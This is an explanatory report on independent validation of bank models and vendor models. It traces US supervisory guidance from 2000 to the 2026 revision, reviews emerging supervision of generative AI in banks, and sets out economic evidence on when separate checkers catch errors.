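# Independent Model Validation and Vendor Models in Banks

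## Bank models, model risk and the people who check them

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan and at what rate, to value securities that rarely trade, and to work out how much capital to hold against losses. A bank runs the same model over thousands of loans or trades, so a mistake in the model repeats wherever the bank uses it. Model validation means checking these models, and since 2000 US supervisors have asked banks to give that work to people who did not build the models. These supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) with a new text (SR 26-2), as the OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains.

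### What counts as a model

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a version of the 2011 text that the agency adopted in 2017, limited the term "model" to quantitative methods that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. A model had an input component that delivered data and assumptions, a processing component that turned them into estimates, and a reporting component that put the estimates into a form that a business could use. The inputs could come from expert judgment, as long as the output was quantitative.

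The current definition, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is narrower. It covers only complex methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the ground that they are new and changing fast.

A mortgage model shows the three parts at work. Probability of default (PD) is a model's estimate of the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period. The Federal Reserve has PD models of its own, which it uses in an annual test of how large banks would fare under hypothetical economic conditions, and it publishes an outline of them in the Federal Reserve's *Descriptions of Supervisory Models*. The inputs to its mortgage model include the borrower's credit score, the size of the original loan relative to the value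 of the house, the type of interest rate, the borrower's payment record, house prices and the unemployment rate. The processing part is a set of five linked regressions. They yield the chance that a loan moves, within one quarter, from one payment status to another: from current to seriously late, say, or from seriously late to default. The resulting PD then goes into a formula for the loss:

Loss = PD × LGD × EAD

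Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the balance that the lender will not recover. Exposure at default (EAD) is the balance outstanding when the borrower defaults. The Federal Reserve (2026) kept most of its 2025 models for the 2026 test, and its list of changes did not include the mortgage PD model.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers makes the mechanics easier to see. Suppose a bank uses one regression in place of five. It multiplies each of the borrower's characteristics by a weight, which the developer estimated from past loans, and adds up the results to get a score, z. It then converts z into a probability between 0 and 1:

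PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For one borrower, z is −3.9, which gives a PD of 2.0% over the next year. If the bank has lent $200,000 and would lose 30% of it in a default, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.30 × $200,000, or $1,200. If unemployment then rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the model adds 0.2 to z for each point, z rises by 0.7 to −3.2. The PD almost doubles to 3.9%, and the expected loss rises to about $2,340. The manager who sets aside money for bad loans may see only this expected loss, added to thousands of others in a report.

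Two estimates of the probability of default (PD) for similar borrowers can differ a good deal without either being wrong, because models define default differently and cover different periods. In the Federal Reserve's models, a mortgage is in default once it is 180 days late, but a corporate loan once it is 90 days late. The mortgage model works quarter by quarter, while the international capital rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) use a one-year PD for loans to companies, governments and banks.

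### Two ways for a model to do harm

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on model output that is wrong or misused. The FDIC treated error and misuse as the two main causes, and they call for different kinds of checking.

A model may be wrong because the developer picked an unsuitable theory, estimated the weights from poor data, took a shortcut to keep the computation manageable, or made a coding error. In the mortgage example, a developer who only had data on loans from years of rising house prices would have seen few defaults, and might well have given house prices too small a weight without any visible error in the arithmetic.

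A sound model can do as much damage as a flawed one when a bank uses it for something outside its design. The Federal Reserve, for example, keeps separate probability-of-default models for fixed-rate and adjustable-rate mortgages. If a bank used a fixed-rate model for adjustable-rate loans, the results would look precise but make no allowance for borrowers whose payments jump when rates rise. Banks sometimes misapply a model on purpose, to cover a new product or market. They also do it unknowingly when they keep using the same model after customers or markets have changed.

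Someone with a model's code, data and documentation has a fair chance of finding a wrong weight, but to find misuse, they need to know what the business does with the output, which the code doesn't show. The bank has to repair a wrong model but may only need to restrict the use of a misused one. Some models are arguably both wrong and misused, such as one built on data from boom years and then used in a slump.

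Banks also have to consider their models together. If the models for approving loans, pricing them and setting reserves all use the same house price forecast, a bad forecast makes all three wrong. The current Federal Reserve guidance, like the text it replaced, lists shared data, assumptions and methods among the sources of aggregate risk.

### Who does what inside a bank

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners that the agency withdrew in April 2026, described a common arrangement called the three lines of defense. The business units that take risks are the first line. An independent risk department is the second, and internal audit is the third.

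Developers build the model, test it and write its documentation. They know it better than anyone else, so a reviewer needs information from them. But the FDIC warned banks against treating developers as an objective source or as the only one.

The business unit that uses a model generally owns it and answers for its performance. Users can be useful critics. A lending manager who sees the model turn down reliable customers will complain, and the complaint may expose a real fault. But the FDIC pointed out that users are less likely to dispute a result that works to their advantage. A trading desk, for example, has little reason to object to a risk figure that is too low.

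A validator is a person or team that checks a model and is not responsible for building or using it. In large banks validators usually sit in the risk department, though a bank can also hire an outside firm. They need the technical skill to analyze a model in detail and enough standing to get it changed or limit its use. Small banks often cannot fully separate these roles. Where developers and validators report to the same manager, the OCC handbook suggested that the bank send their disagreements to a management committee, with that manager abstaining from the vote.

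Internal auditors check that validators did their work on schedule, that the bank's list of models is complete, and that the validators have the competence and incentives to report what they find. They do not repeat the validation itself. The auditors report to the board of directors, which is ultimately responsible for model risk and delegates its daily management to senior managers. Examiners from the OCC, a supervisor outside the bank, generally judged a bank's validation process by its documentation, the problems it had uncovered and what management had done about them.

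At each layer beyond the validators, reviewers look less at the model and more at the records of other people's checks, so the validators' own work matters most. But their separation from developers is easy to erode. The OCC observed that the people who lead development and validation tend to have very similar technical skills and therefore consult one another informally, which could jeopardize the independence of both groups.

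### What a validator does

Validation determines whether a model performs as expected for its intended use and what its limits are. It has three parts: a review of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis.

A model is conceptually sound if its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. The validator reads the developer's documentation, asks why the developer chose these variables over others, compares the method with alternatives, and checks that the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's own. Validators also commonly use sensitivity analysis, changing a model's inputs or parameters to see how its output responds. In the invented example, higher unemployment raised the PD from 2.0% to 3.9%, a change that is at least in the right direction and of a believable size. If the PD had fallen, or had risen to 40%, the validator would have rechecked the code. Changing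 several inputs at once can expose interactions that changing them one at a time would miss, and testing extreme values helps show where the model stops being reliable.

Ongoing monitoring begins once the bank puts the model to use. Validators confirm that the incoming data are still accurate, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that the business has not started using the model for new purposes. They also review overrides, where staff replace the model's output with their own judgment. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently outperform the model, are often a sign that it needs rebuilding.

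Much of the monitoring relies on benchmarking, which compares a model's output with that of another model or data source. Some banks build a second, "challenger" model for this. A gap between the bank's model and the benchmark does not prove the bank's model wrong, because the benchmark may be wrong or the two may define default differently. A close match is evidence in the model's favor, but the FDIC cautioned that it could give a bank a "false degree of comfort". Two models that use the same flawed credit bureau data can agree closely and both be wrong.

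Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happened. Backtesting is the strict form, which uses a period not used to build the model. If a bank has 10,000 borrowers, each with a PD of 2%, it should expect about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, the count would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95 years out of 100, and 300 defaults would be strong evidence that the model underestimated defaults. But a recession causes many borrowers to default together, so the true range is much wider and one year's count is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

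The model's intended use also matters. A model can rank borrowers correctly by risk while understating every borrower's probability of default by half. Such a model may be good enough for choosing among applicants, but it would be dangerous for setting reserves.

Trading produces results much faster than lending does. Its main risk measure is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days, such as 1%. A bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million at that level should lose more than $10 million on two or three of the year's roughly 250 trading days. The validator counts the days on which losses exceeded VaR and checks whether they cluster, since a model can produce the right number of them and still fail if they all fall in the same two weeks. Banks use VaR and similar measures to determine how much capital to hold against their trading, so an estimate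 that is too low saves the bank money until losses occur. VaR also depends on other models, because one of its main inputs is the portfolio's current value, which has to be estimated for securities that seldom trade.

For some models, the bank never learns the true outcome. Nobody knows how much money laundering passed through a bank last year, so nobody can count everything a detection model missed. The OCC handbook described a partial substitute, in which the bank reviews a sample of the transactions that raised no alert to look for missed cases.

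### Why banks buy models

A vendor model is a model, or part of one, that a bank buys from an outside firm, which usually keeps its code, data or method secret. The credit score in the mortgage example comes from a vendor model. The Federal Reserve uses a commercially available credit bureau score or an equivalent, so even a model that a central bank built for its own use relies on a vendor model.

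Banks buy vendor models largely for the data behind them. A lender has records only of its own customers, and a small one may have too few defaults to estimate anything from, whereas a vendor can pool the records of many lenders. Buying a model can also be more efficient than building one, and some banks have no staff who could build one. The FDIC accepted the use of vendor models by less complex banks, provided that they still chose models and variables to fit their own size and business.

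When a bank buys a model from a vendor, its validators may be unable to see the code, and they have no authority over the people who wrote it. Many vendors supply reports of independent validations or certifications, but the OCC told banks not to take validation reports at face value. When many banks buy the same model, an error in it affects all of them, and no single bank can remove that problem. A bank that compares its results with its competitors' will find that they agree, which can falsely reassure it that the model is right.

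Independent validation depends on the idea that people who did not build a model will find faults its developers missed and get them fixed. That is plausible, and evidence can help show whether a check by separate people gives real assurance. It can also help show whether the check still does so when the checkers and developers rely on the same model, data or vendor, or when the vendor keeps the model's workings hidden.

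## What supervisors have asked of validators, 2000 to 2026

US supervisors have set out what they want from model validation three times. The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (Bulletin 2000-16, 2000) covered only validation. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011), which the OCC also issued, expanded the scope to everything a bank does with a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) is the current version, and all three federal agencies share it. Each time, supervisors wanted someone other than the developer to examine the model critically. They have changed their positions on how separate that person has to be, what that person can do about a bad model, how often the check should happen, and what happens when a bank does not do it.

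### How separate the validator has to be

By 2000 the OCC had seen several banks suffer serious damage because managers relied on wrong estimates of price or exposure, or read more into a model's results than the model could support. It wrote that in many other cases banks had avoided large losses only by luck. It wanted validation to be independent of model construction "to the extent feasible".

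Whether independent review was feasible depended largely on a bank's size. A large bank with several modeling teams could have one team review another's work, while a small bank might employ a single modeler. If a small bank could not arrange an effective independent review, the OCC wanted senior managers to approve every model used for pricing or for compliance with risk limits, including its concept and main assumptions. The modeler had to explain those assumptions clearly. This is a weak substitute for independent review because a manager who cannot follow the mathematics has to trust the modeler's account.

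The OCC also argued for independence on the grounds that people can change a model to hide something, a reason supervisors did not repeat in 2011 or 2026. A small change in the assumed volatility of interest rates can sharply lower a model's estimate of the bank's exposure to those rates, or raise the value of its derivatives. Senior managers will seldom notice such a change, which may conceal a trading loss or a breach of a risk limit. The OCC therefore recommended that banks record every change and send it for independent review. It suggested that they allow changes only at set times, and it expected them to prevent developers and users from altering the code on their own. Without such controls, the model in use may differ from the one the validator approved.

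In 2011 supervisors treated independence as a means to "effective challenge", which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives were strengthened by separation from development, by pay, and by a culture in which people felt free to question decisions. Under the version of the guidance that the FDIC later adopted, validators were generally not supposed to be responsible for developing or using the model, or to have a stake in whether it passed. Developers and users could still do some of the validation work, as long as an independent person reviewed it critically and ran further checks. Supervisors also suggested tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they had been.

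Under the 2011 text, independence was "not an end in itself", and supervisors were to judge it "by actions and outcomes". They could look at the documentation, the problems that objective reviewers had found, and what managers had done about them. By that standard, a small bank whose two modelers had forced each other to withdraw a faulty model would do better than a bank with a large, separate validation department that never found anything. But a short list of findings may mean either that the models are good or that the validators are not looking very hard, and an examiner can only tell which by having someone check some of the models again.

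The agencies kept effective challenge in 2026. The people who provide it still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The agencies also added that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review" rather than on how the bank organizes its risk management. That addition alone is close to what supervisors said in 2011 about actions and outcomes. The agencies made a larger change by removing the description of the usual validator as someone with no responsibility for the model and no stake in the result, along with the advice on pay. The Federal Reserve still mentions conflicts of interest, such as incentives that pull development and validation groups in different directions, and asks banks to make clear who is accountable for what.

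Under the 2026 text, a bank could therefore have one team whose members check each other's models, if they do it rigorously. That may work well in some banks, but rigor is much harder for an examiner to assess than a reporting line, which is shown on an organization chart.

### What the validator can do about a bad model

Finding a fault in a model achieves little if the bank keeps using the model unchanged. In 2000 the OCC addressed this by requiring validation before a model went into production. An independent unit or an outside reviewer had to document the tests and the reasons for concluding that the model was valid. Internal auditors then had to verify that no model had gone into production without the validation unit's formal approval, which gave validators a veto, at least on paper.

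The 2011 guidance extended validators' authority to models already in use. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until they were fixed. If the deficiencies were too deep to fix, the bank was to reject the model. Validators needed explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings, and the manager they reported to needed enough stature to get a response. The staff who controlled model risk were to have authority to restrict the use of models. They could also exempt a model from the usual validation temporarily, but the bank was to limit that power with deadlines and restrictions on the model's use.

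The FDIC text also included a practical test of influence, namely whether there was a pattern of actual cases in which the bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation. This is a better test than job titles or committee charters, and an outsider can apply it with only the bank's records. However, a bank can easily satisfy it by making many trivial changes.

The 2026 text has much less on validators' authority. Under it, those who challenge a model should have the influence to effect change, and validation should clarify how the bank may use the model and whether corrective action may be warranted. The agencies left out the explicit authority to restrict models and the instruction to reject those with severe faults. A bank can keep both in its own policies, and many large banks probably will, but a validator in a dispute with a trading desk can no longer cite a sentence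 from the supervisor that settles who has the authority.

The agencies also became somewhat more willing to let banks use models before validating them. In 2011 a bank could use a model before the necessary validation if, for instance, it had too little data to carry out the tests, provided that it told the model's users and added other controls. In 2026 the Federal Reserve's example is an urgent business need. The bank should then make the model's limitations known and consider restricting or closely monitoring its use. A validator can confirm a shortage of data, but the business unit that wants the model is often the one that judges whether the need is urgent.

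### How often, and for which models

In 2000, the OCC wanted banks to compare estimates with results continually, but it set no general timetable. It was more specific about some assumptions. For example, banks that hold mortgages have to predict how many borrowers will repay early when interest rates fall, and the OCC wanted them to compare those predictions with actual repayments every month.

In 2011, supervisors introduced a minimum frequency for model reviews, under which banks were to review each model at least annually. The reviewer had to decide whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient, and could simply affirm the earlier work. Supervisors called a full validation at some fixed interval "generally good practice" and let the bank choose the interval. People often mistook the annual review for a full validation, and the confusion persisted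 until the OCC clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models annually.

In 2026 the agencies dropped the annual review. The timing and frequency of validation now vary with a model's purpose and method, how often and how much the bank changes it, the available data and other practical constraints. The agencies instead offer a way to rank models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's business decisions depend on the model's output, and can be measured by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgment, and a model that serves a regulatory requirement or manages financial risk is generally more material. A bank then considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which is higher when the model is more complex, relies on more critical assumptions or has weaker data.

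A PD model for a $20 billion mortgage portfolio would rank high on both parts of materiality, and one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch on Fridays would rank low. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that a bank could limit its oversight of a low-risk, immaterial model to identifying it and monitoring its performance. That frees validators to work on the mortgage model, which is sensible if the ranking is right. But the bank does the ranking, and a model can become more important afterward. The agencies ask banks to watch for this, but an annual review required someone to look at every model, even if no one suspected that it had become important.

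Supervisors now consider the size of the bank as well as the size of each model. In 2000 the OCC wanted every bank, whatever its size, to have a formal validation policy. The Federal Reserve applied SR 11-7 to all the banks it supervised, with allowance for size and complexity. In 2017 the FDIC generally exempted banks with under $1 billion in assets. The agencies expect the current guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is relevant to smaller banks mainly if they use many complex models or have moved beyond ordinary community banking.

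The agencies also narrowed the range of harms that count as model risk. The 2011 definition included damage to a bank's reputation. The 2026 definition covers only adverse financial consequences, in line with the Federal Reserve's announcement in June 2025 that its examiners would no longer consider reputational risk.

### What force the guidance has

None of these documents is a law, but a bank had good reason to comply with guidance from the agency that examined it. US law lets supervisors act against unsafe or unsound practices, and both examiners and banks can use guidance to judge how that broad phrase is likely to apply to a particular case. In 2000 the OCC wrote that using unvalidated models to manage a bank's risks was potentially an unsafe and unsound practice. In 2011 the Federal Reserve said that supervisors would use SR 11-7 in assessing banks, and that all banks should make their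 policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations".

That status came into dispute in 2019, when Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires federal agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. The Federal Reserve, which had never sent them SR 11-7, replied that its supervisory letters are not binding and only make its views transparent.

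GAO concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 was a rule anyway. The Act takes its definition from an older law on administrative procedure, under which a rule is an agency statement of general applicability and future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. SR 11-7 fit that definition because it came from an agency, had future effect, and set out what the Federal Reserve expected under its power to keep banks safe and sound. None of the Act's three exceptions applied. The letter covered all banks under the Federal Reserve's jurisdiction rather than particular parties, it did not concern the agency's own management or staff, and it was not a purely procedural matter with no substantial effect on outsiders, because it could lead banks to change how they ran their core business. The Act applied even though the letter was not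 binding, since Congress had meant it to cover guidelines and policy statements too. According to American Banker's *GAO finds Obama-era Fed guidance should have been issued as rules*, Tillis was one of five Republican senators who had raised such questions, and GAO found that three of the four Federal Reserve letters at issue were rules.

In this decision, GAO described SR 11-7 as non-binding and found only that the Federal Reserve should have submitted it to Congress. The letter stayed in place for another six and a half years. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a 2026 opinion piece, overstates the decision by citing it as evidence that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory expectation whatever its label. By GAO's reasoning, the 2026 guidance is probably a rule as well, because it too applies generally and is forward-looking.

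In 2026 the agencies wrote that their guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. The FDIC's notice to the banks it supervises, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. That wording is more accurate, because a footnote to the guidance still allows supervisory action for violations of law, or for unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The law firm Davis Polk calls this footnote a backstop.

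The promise changed less than it seems to, because the agencies had already said much the same about all their guidance in regulations adopted in 2021. Still, a bank that reads it on the second page of the document will take it seriously. An examiner who finds that a bank has no independent validators cannot object on the ground that SR 26-2 describes them as sound practice. The examiner has to show that this bank's models, as it uses them, put it in danger, which is harder before anything has gone wrong, when validation is most useful.

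Supervisors also used softer language in 2026, mostly describing what "sound practice involves", whereas in 2011 they told banks what they "should" do in almost every paragraph.

### The argument over the 2026 revision

The OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examiners on real risks. The law firm Davis Polk reported a widely held view that the 2011 guidance was too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. It defined models broadly, and a footnote added that even qualitative methods outside the definition should face "a rigorous control process". Critics said that examiners had used the footnote to apply all of the guidance to tools that were not models. If validators spend their time on spreadsheets, they have less time for the models that could cause the bank to fail. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, lists the narrower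 definition first among the main changes and describes the new approach as more flexible and based on principles.

A second argument for the revision is that SR 11-7 did not suit AI. It was written for statistical models, which usually give the same output each time for the same input and whose design a validator can read. A large language model, which generates text by predicting it piece by piece, may answer the same question differently when asked twice. The American Banker piece criticizes the revision but accepts that applying the old guidance rigidly to such systems created uncertainty that slowed thoughtful use, and that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit.

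The paper objects that supervisors put nothing in place of SR 11-7 for AI agents. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, a validator and a monitoring schedule. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, often work in groups where one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an error can pass through several agents before anyone notices it. Someone at the bank must still be responsible for the whole chain, and the paper doubts that most banks could name that person. The concern about chains is valid but not unique to AI. Supervisors already ask banks to consider dependencies among their models, and they could have added a sentence extending that request to agents.

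The same author credits SR 11-7 with protecting economic stability for 15 years but gives no evidence that validation under it prevented particular losses. The examples in the piece lend some support to the revision. Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal auditors, but these structures existed on paper without providing real challenge. The agencies may have had this problem in mind when they gave the rigor of a review more weight than organizational structure.

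Others worried more about who would enforce the guidance than about its text. In March 2026, a month before the revision, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported warnings from risk managers that US agencies were substituting banks' internal auditors for their own supervisors, which could compromise independence because internal auditors work for the bank. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee later called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Those policies are separate from SR 26-2 but also loosen supervision.

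The case for ranking models by materiality seems strong, and a bank that followed the 2026 text in good faith could validate its important models as well as before. The promise of no criticism is harder to defend. The revision relies on rigor instead of fixed structure and dates, and rigor costs money that a business unit would rather not spend. By giving up the visible requirements, the agencies had more reason than before to let examiners criticize a bank whose reviews were poor. It is too early for much evidence on whether banks have cut back on validation since April.

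### Supervising generative AI without guidance

SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, though it does cover other kinds of AI, such as machine-learning models that predict defaults. In a footnote, the agencies tell banks to use their existing risk management and governance to determine the right controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, concluded that banks are still obliged to address the risks of generative and agentic AI.

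In April the agencies also said they would soon publish a request for information on model risk management, and in particular on banks' use of AI. Such a request gathers evidence and opinion and creates no duties, though the answers may shape later guidance. The request was still only planned in early July (Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*).

The OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun discussing AI in every routine examination, according to Tolomia's summary of a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter. Examiners asked what technical limits a bank had placed on its AI systems, how people reviewed the output, whether the bank could shut a system down in an emergency, who had the power to step in, and what the backup plan was. They also asked about vendors and their subcontractors, and whether AI tools were using data without authorization.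 The agencies were mainly gathering facts and did not require particular practices.

Examiners had no rulebook for AI, so they were extending their existing tools to cover it, including those for model risk, even though the agencies had just excluded AI from their model risk guidance. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, saw no problem with the general approach and argued that examiners already had tools they could use. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, was less sure. In a May speech that Tolomia quotes, she said that banks were relying on existing frameworks to guide their use of AI, and that the agencies should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future".

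Next, in September 2026, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published a playbook with questions that examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and tiers for sorting uses by risk (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many small ones for which the federal guidance has little relevance. Later that month state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) presents their request as the reverse of the federal agencies' decision to exclude agentic AI from their guidance. By October federal and other banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people who spoke to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny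 as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, gave examiners a more systematic framework for evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The name is misleading because the OCC, following an executive order published in October, uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's promise and potential. The term therefore covers a customer service chatbot. The OCC also disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it.

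The OCC's super intelligence framework is a list of things for examiners to consider, with sixteen components ranging from privacy to internal audit. It creates no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks will still read it closely. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, says that it offers insight into what examiners may look at.

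Its central idea is that controls could be stronger where a failure could have greater consequences, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This example fits poorly with SR 26-2, which does not count such rule-following software as a model, so the agent would not be subject to model validation at all. The November approach is better on this point, because a bank loses money through what a system does, even when its code is simple.

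According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC says that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for generative and agentic AI, but that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation. Relevant factors include the possible consequences, how quickly the system changes, how much its output varies for the same input, and whether it relies on a vendor or on continuously updated models. The range, rigor, frequency and independence of testing may also depend on materiality. The OCC says that uses with higher consequences may warrant more independent validation, tighter limits on autonomy and more direct human oversight. It groups testing, documentation, vendor risk, and internal audit and independent challenge under assurance, which is meant to provide evidence that the controls continue to work.

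Banks can thus now adjust the degree of independence for each use of AI, though some of the listed considerations could conflict. A system that changes every week needs checking more often, but few banks could arrange a fully independent review each week. They may well settle for frequent tests by the team that runs the system and occasional reviews by outsiders. The framework also asks examiners to distinguish two kinds of human control. In one, a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. In the other, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Neither amounts to validation, since someone who approves a hundred decisions a day cannot also assess whether the system's design is sound.

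### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors have kept more of what the US agencies dropped. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its statement SS1/23 in 2023. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Independent validation is one of its five principles, and each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for overall model risk. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it could cover systems that produce text.

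Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks and has no size threshold like the US figure of $30 billion, though it allows lighter treatment for smaller institutions and less risky models. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. A bank that operates in both Toronto and New York may therefore have to treat a language model as a model under the Canadian guideline, even though the US supervisors' guidance on models does not apply to it.

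## What a separate check can catch in theory

The usual argument for separating validators from developers is that a separate reviewer has less reason to want the model to pass. The reviewer also needs enough data to tell a bad model from a good one, and must not make the same mistakes as the developer. Economists and computer scientists have studied these conditions, mostly without banks' model validators in mind, and their results give a rough idea of how much a separate check can catch.

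### Why developers and users are weak critics

A developer who finds a serious fault in a finished model has to admit a mistake, redo the work and perhaps miss a deadline. If the developer keeps quiet, the fault may not show for years, and by then its effects can be blamed on a recession. Honest developers are also poorly placed to criticize their own work, because someone who found an assumption reasonable when building a model will usually still find it reasonable when reviewing it.

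Users have more distance from the model, but they go easy on results that favor them and focus on the parts that affect their own measured performance or pay, as the FDIC noted. They may not object if the model hardly affects their results or if they think changing it would cost too much. Some also conclude that model risk is low because the decisions have turned out well so far.

If a bank relies on users' complaints to find faulty models, the errors that remain will tend to understate risk. Suppose that 50 of a bank's models overstate risk and 50 understate it. Lending staff lose business when a model overstates risk, so they complain and get 40 of those models fixed. They complain about only five of the models that understate risk, and those are fixed too. The bank now has 55 faulty models instead of 100, but 45 of them understate risk, and their errors add up.

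One remedy is to give a second person the opposite incentive. The economists Dewatripont and Tirole argued that an organization can decide better if two people argue for opposing causes, as prosecutors and defense lawyers do, than if one person weighs both sides. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, tested this idea on about 76,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. The bank rewarded loan officers for volume and paid risk managers a fixed salary. Officers could approve safer-looking loans alone but needed a risk manager's approval above a set level of risk.

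Berg compared loans on either side of that threshold and used a change in the threshold in May 2009. Risk managers' involvement cut the default rate by more than half. Before the change, among borrowers with ratings of 3 and 4 on a scale where 1 was best, 5.26% of loans below the threshold defaulted within two years, compared with 1.77% of those above it, even though the loans above it were larger relative to the value of the house. Officers could have altered an application to avoid review, so Berg also ran the analysis with the figures they had first entered, and the result held.

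This is good evidence that a separate person with a different incentive can improve decisions. It also counts against the theory that employees work less carefully when they feel controlled, or at least suggests that any such effect was small at this bank. But the risk managers judged loans and could veto them. A validator judges a model that may be used for thousands of loans, often waits longer to learn whether the judgment was right, and may have no veto.

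### Separate on paper

A checker who reports to a different manager may still have the same incentive as the person being checked. In their 2009 paper *Financial Risk Management*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar worked out when an independent risk manager fails to restrain a trader. In their model, the trader picks one of two assets, and the risk manager approves or rejects the choice. Both see a public signal that identifies the better asset correctly with probability θ, which is above one half. Asset 1 is riskier and pays more if it succeeds. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, and so prefers asset 1 even when the signal favors asset 2.

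When the signal favors asset 2, the trader follows it only if

θ × F(θh₂) × g₂ > (1 − θ) × F((1 − θ)h₁) × g₁

Here g₁ and g₂ are the trader's rewards if asset 1 or asset 2 succeeds, and h₁ and h₂ are the risk manager's. F is the chance of approval, which depends on the risk manager's expected reward because approving a trade uses up capital, and the risk manager approves only if that reward exceeds the capital's cost. Each side of the inequality is the chance that the asset succeeds, times the chance of approval, times the trader's reward.

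The condition is simpler if the risk manager earns the same from either asset and the cost of capital is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. The trader then follows the signal as long as g₁/g₂ is below (θ/(1 − θ))². If the signal is right 70% of the time, the limit is about 5.4, so the trader follows it unless success with the risky asset pays more than 5.4 times as much. If the trader needed no approval, the limit would be only 2.3. It would also be 2.3 if the trader could always overrule the risk manager, so a validator's standing matters as well as their independence.

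The risk manager's pay matters in the same way. If the risk manager also earns twice as much from the risky asset, the limit falls from 5.4 to 2.7, and most of the benefit of separation is gone. Poorer information also weakens the check. With a signal that is right only 60% of the time, the limit is 2.25 with a veto and 1.5 without one. A bank can exceed any of these limits by offering traders a large enough bonus.

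Landier and colleagues also considered that a trader who stands to gain a great deal can share some of it with the risk manager as a favor, for example by offering the prospect of a better job on the trading side. Many validators could earn more in the business units whose models they check, so even when the bank tells them to be critical, they may also want to please the people who could hire them.

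The clearest evidence on how pay affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the outside firms that inspected them. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. Yet auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues.

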